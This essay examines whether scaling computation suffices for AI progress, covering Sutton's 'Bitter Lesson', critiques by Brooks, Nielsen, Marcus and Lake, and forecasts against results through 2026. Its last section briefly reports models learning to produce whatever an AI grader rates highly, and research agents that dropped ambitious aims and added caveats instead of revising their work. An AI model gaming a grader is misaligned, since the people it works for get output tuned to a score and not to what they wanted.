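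Another of Davidson's examples shows how the same progress can be divided in two ways. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, using better algorithms. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the total progress is worth a tenfold increase in computing:

| Order of the changes | Credit to computing | Credit to algorithms |
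|---|---|---|
| More computing first, then better algorithms | 3 times | 3.3 times |
| Better algorithms first, then more computing | 4 times | 2.5 times |

The second row is based on the assumption that, at the 2025 scale, the old algorithms would have needed only 2.5 times as much computing to match the new ones. Both rows are valid. Davidson guesses that the difference is small for companies that measure their progress every few months, because their computing grows little between measurements, but it could be very large over a decade in which training runs grew 300,000-fold.

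Changes that arrive together are similarly hard to credit separately. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that capabilities began improving two to three times as fast when reasoning models arrived. Within the same few months, developers had also increased reinforcement learning and the computing that models use while answering. Reasoning at length was a new method, but its benefit comes from doing more arithmetic per question. To divide the credit, a company would have to train models using its old methods with new amounts of computing and its new methods with old amounts, then publish the results. Davidson has asked AI companies for this kind of data.

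## Was scaling up these methods enough?

Researchers who disagree about whether scaling is enough for general intelligence often have different claims in mind:

- The same algorithms will produce it if they get enough computing.
- Neural networks or evolutionary methods will produce it, but they will need new designs and new training goals along the way.
- Nobody has to build knowledge of the world into the system by hand, because the system can learn it.

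An argument can refute one of these claims without refuting the others. Adding layers to a plain network made it worse until He and colleagues introduced skip connections, so more computing with the same design was not enough in this case. But the resulting residual network was still a neural network, and its skip connections contained no knowledge about photographs.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

The best-known case for relying on computing was *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods able to use more computing had won in the end. A researcher whose computer never gets faster can improve a program only by adding human knowledge, which helps for a while. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and before long a simpler method on a much faster machine does better. By then the added knowledge has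 often made the older program too complicated to benefit from the new machines.

| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Knowledge of the game's special structure | Deep search on special hardware, which beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | Human understanding, to reduce the need for search | Search combined with learning from self-play, about 20 years later |
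| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, and later neural networks |
| Vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed features | Convolutional networks |

Sutton thought researchers should give AI systems methods for discovering things and leave out what people have already discovered, including their ideas about space, objects and other agents. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computing power. Genetic algorithms are a form of search, though he did not discuss them.

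Sutton argues against hand-built knowledge. His examples give less support to the claim that more computing is enough, because new methods arrived along with the faster machines. He wrote that the computing helped once somebody had found a way to use it. He also picked the examples and did not look for fields where hand-built knowledge had kept its lead.

### Replies from Brooks and Nielsen

Six days later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks answered in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that the human work had only shifted to other parts of the process. People designed convolution so that a network would not have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Without it, he thought, training would take many orders of magnitude more computing. People also collect the images, choose the labels, and design a suitable network and training procedure for each problem.

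Brooks thought the networks performed poorly where designers had left something out. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person knows that stop signs are red and can recognise red in almost any light, but a network has to learn this from how pixel colours vary across millions of photographs.

His point is strong against the claim that more computing is enough, since the successful networks of the period all depended on a great deal of design. It is weaker as a defence of hand-built knowledge, because choosing how to connect a network's layers is different from writing down facts such as the colour of a stop sign, and one design can serve many subjects. Sutton had also acknowledged that vision networks still used convolution.

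Brooks also objected to how much money and power these methods required. Only very large companies could afford to train many of the new networks, and chips were improving more slowly than before. The computers in a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts, 125 times the brain's 20 watts. These are good reasons to look for methods that are cheaper and use less power, but they don't show that an expensive method would fail for somebody who could afford it.

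In later notes on Sutton's essay, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen re-examined the chess example. Deep Blue, which won in 1997, searched about 200 million positions per second, but it evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge. One feature gave a rook about half the usual credit for a file if the pawn in the way could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's developers said this feature was critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen therefore considered the machine a hybrid of search and human knowledge. AlphaZero later did without such features, as Sutton would have predicted, but Nielsen guessed that its method would have lost to Deep Blue on 1997 computers.

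Nielsen also complained that Sutton's claim that general methods "ultimately" win could mean in five years or in a hundred. Someone choosing a method for the next decade needs to know which. Nielsen added that nobody used deep learning to build a pocket calculator, and that human insight had helped more than faster chips in factoring large numbers. These examples limit how widely Sutton's lesson applies, but people's general intelligence doesn't depend much on either task.

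### Marcus's list of limits

A year before Sutton's essay, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, "may well be approaching a wall". Marcus (2018) listed ten of its limits and suggested that general intelligence would require other techniques too. He conceded that little else might be needed if data and computing power were infinite. But real data are finite, and he thought that networks handled cases between their training examples much better than cases outside that range.

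In "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" (2018), Gary Marcus invented the word "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, to show how people learn. Anyone given that definition can immediately say whether they have a schmister. The neural networks of 2018 had no mechanism for learning from a definition, and worked best with thousands or millions of examples. They also treated a sentence as a sequence of words, although its meaning depends on how phrases are nested. "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" contain the same words but lead to different conclusions about who is leaving whom.

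Some of his best evidence came from an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who inserted distracting sentences into the passages of the SQuAD reading test. A passage about a Super Bowl quarterback, for example, gained a sentence about a made-up quarterback in another game. Average accuracy across 16 networks fell from 75% to 36%.

*Deep Learning* shows convincingly that networks trained in the usual ways of 2018 lacked abilities that people have. Marcus's conclusion that neural networks needed a supplement goes beyond this evidence, because none of the experiments tested much larger networks or different training goals. The survey *Recent Advances in Deep Learning* (2018) lists his proposed remedies, which included hybrids with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, as well as more unsupervised learning. A year later, GPT-2 demonstrated training by predicting raw text, which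 is close to unsupervised learning.

### Lake and the Frostbite challenge

Lake, Ullman and colleagues made a more constructive criticism in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016, published in a journal with commentaries in 2017). They distinguished recognising patterns from building models of how the world works. Such models make it possible to explain what happened, imagine what could have happened instead, and plan. Infants already expect objects to be solid and to keep existing, and they understand that other people have goals. A child who watches an expert play a new video game can therefore guess which objects are good or bad before playing.

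"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" used the Atari game Frostbite as its main example. DQN played it for about 924 hours and still scored less than 10% of what a professional tester managed after two hours. Improved versions came close to the tester's score with the same amount of play, but one of them had reached only 19% of that score after 116 hours and less than 4% after two. People can also change their aim without practising again, for instance to get the lowest possible score or to stop just short of 1,000 points. DQN's value estimates applied only to maximising points, so it would have needed retraining for each new aim.

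DQN did poorly at Frostbite partly because it explored badly. Uber's genetic algorithm later scored slightly more than the human tester without any knowledge of physics or psychology, though it took about 190 days of play. The better argument against relying on scale alone is therefore that these methods learned more slowly and less flexibly than people. People learn Frostbite quickly because they bring years of experience to it, while DQN began with random weights.

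Lake and colleagues left open whether infants are born with their knowledge or learn it. Their evidence suggests that a system needs knowledge of objects and goals before it can learn a new game quickly, but not that engineers must build it in. In a 2017 commentary, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind accepted most of the ingredients Lake's group listed, but wanted machines to learn them, because people cannot hand-build a model for every new subject.

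### What was reasonable to believe in 2019?

By 2019 there was good reason to reject the claim that existing algorithms only needed more computing power. Most of the decade's large advances had also needed a new idea, such as rectified units, skip connections or attention. Hestness and colleagues had found that errors in word prediction fell very slowly as training data increased.

It was much harder to judge whether neural networks would be enough with further improvements. The record fitted both the view that researchers would keep removing obstacles, as they had so far, and the view that networks kept failing in new ways because something was missing. GPT-2 was probably the best evidence for the optimistic view, since it had learned several tasks without specific training and did better with each increase in size. Yet its summaries were barely better than randomly chosen sentences, and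 networks were still failing simple tests of grammar and word combination. The evidence ruled out neither view and gave no sound basis for predicting when general machine intelligence would arrive.

The trend supported Sutton on hand-built knowledge, although much of the evidence came from games. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but AlphaStar needed them, and OpenAI Five relied on rewards that people had designed. Recordings of human play contain human knowledge, but nobody had to write it out as rules. That difference became much more important when networks learned from text.

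The case for scaling up evolution was weaker. Uber's genetic algorithm still scored far below the best gradient-based method on the Atari game Asterix after running six times longer, and nobody had evolved the weights of a network close to GPT-2 in size.

### What happened next

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, came close to isolating the effect of more computing, because it kept GPT-2's design and training goal almost unchanged but had more than a hundred times as many weights. On LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 76.2%, and to 86.4% when the input included a few worked examples. GPT-3 could also use a made-up word in a sentence after reading one definition of it, the sort of learning Marcus had illustrated with "schmister".

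Some of the limits Marcus listed therefore came from the size or training of the networks he was discussing. He was right that networks needed far more data than people, and GPT-3 was trained on hundreds of billions of words. But once trained, it could often do a new task with a few examples or none.

Enlarging networks in the same way eventually stopped being the best way to improve them. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which were trained to reason at length through reinforcement learning, outperformed GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text. This is evidence that more computing alone is not enough, and that neural networks could go much further with new training goals.

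Language models also learned to use tools, including search engines and programs they write and run themselves. Marcus could fairly count this as the supplement he had called for, because a program follows explicit rules. But the network determines which program to write and when to run it, so a modern model with tools depends much less on hand-built knowledge than Deep Blue did.

Vision provided a direct test of Brooks's claim about convolution. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained transformers on images with very little built-in knowledge of images. Trained on the 1.3 million images of the ImageNet contest, the transformers did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks. Transformers trained first on 300 million images did better than the convolutional networks. Built-in structure became less useful as data grew, as Sutton's argument implies. But the transformer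 was still a human invention, which supports Brooks.

Learned systems also gained some of the abilities that Lake and colleagues had asked for. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in late 2019, learned a model of each game and planned with that model instead of searching with the game's rules. BBF later achieved a better-than-human average score on Atari games after two hours of practice. These systems are good evidence that fast learning and planning don't require people to build in the laws of physics, though neither shows that networks understand objects as infants do.

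In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven math problems with a million-dollar prize each. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Marcus had called it "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted something like this in July 2025.

| Prediction or claim | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
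| Sutton: general methods that use more computing overtake hand-built knowledge | Held in language and vision, with the help of new designs |
| Brooks: AI will still need human ingenuity in its networks, data and training | Held, although AI now does part of this work |
| Brooks: relying on ever more computing is unsustainable | Universities no longer train the leading models, but progress continued |
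| Marcus: deep learning may be approaching a wall | Did not hold |
| Marcus: deep learning needs other techniques as a supplement | Held in part, through tools and conventional programs |
| Lake and colleagues: human-like learning needs models of objects, causes and goals | Open, but machines acquired some of these abilities without hand-built models |

Like Marcus, many others expected a slowdown. As late as 2021, AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, a report by a panel of AI researchers, suggested that the dominance of deep learning might be ending. Its more cautious point, that learning systems benefit when people choose the right architecture for the job, has held up better.

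### Researchers' doubts in 2025

In 2025, many researchers still doubted that scaling would be enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, two thirds of them academics. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. More than 60% thought that a system with human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic.

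Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* presents the result as a verdict on whether neural networks alone will be enough, but the question was about scaling current approaches. Someone who expects neural networks to succeed after two more inventions as important as the transformer could also have answered that scaling was unlikely to work. The figure for symbolic methods is more relevant to neural networks in general, but it is unclear how to classify a network that writes and runs its own programs.

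Evolution had even less support. About a third of respondents to the survey reported in AAAI (2025) chose to answer its questions on embodied AI (AI with a body, such as a robot). Of those, 35% considered artificial evolution a promising route.

Sutton also came to doubt language models, although many people regard them as the best example of his lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn to imitate what people write instead of learning from the results of their own actions. They rely on enormous amounts of human knowledge as well as computing, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Reinforcement learning on reasoning partly addresses his objection, because the reward depends on whether the model's own attempt succeeded. The objection still applies after training, since a model's weights normally stay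 fixed while people use it.

### Forecasts and results

The survey's respondents gave their views just before a period of very fast progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with results over the following 18 months or so. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

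| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
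| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights.

His scoring is strong evidence that confident predictions of stalled progress were wrong for these years, but it doesn't show that more computing alone was responsible for the progress. He had identified four causes: larger pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computing while answering, and software that lets models act as agents. These fit the claim that neural networks can keep improving with new methods. Most of the underestimates concerned tests with definite scores. Forecasters who expected no large effect on employment or economic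 output by 2026 were right.

### Tasks that are hard to score

That pattern fits a view that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put forward in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can easily verify success and open-ended ones where it can't. They also think the speed at which people and organisations adapt will limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities will.

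Much of their evidence comes from an experiment that all three ran with other researchers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent using Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and additional computing for experiments. It had to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference, and one of the original paper's authors reviewed the result.

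The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas, close to the original researchers', but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial data. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways.

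Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledged both problems. Developers have since released stronger models. The experiment is good evidence of a gap in mid-2026, but a single round of tests cannot show that the gap is growing.

Data from everyday use offer some support for that part of the claim. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked at AI use inside OpenAI and Google and found that the tasks AI could handle in real work were much shorter than extrapolations from benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations had predicted.

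A plausible reason for such a gap is that reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a proof or a program is much easier to score than a choice of research question. Developers can use another AI model as the judge, but the model being trained may then learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a model that solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but often has trouble working out what its user wanted.

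If good scoring is the obstacle, more computing could make the problem worse, because a stronger search is better at finding flaws in a score. Better ways of judging open-ended work would then help more than larger training runs. But the gap may also close, as did the one Todd expected in mathematics. Repeating the same open-ended tests with each new generation of models, as Kapoor and colleagues plan to do, would help show which is happening.
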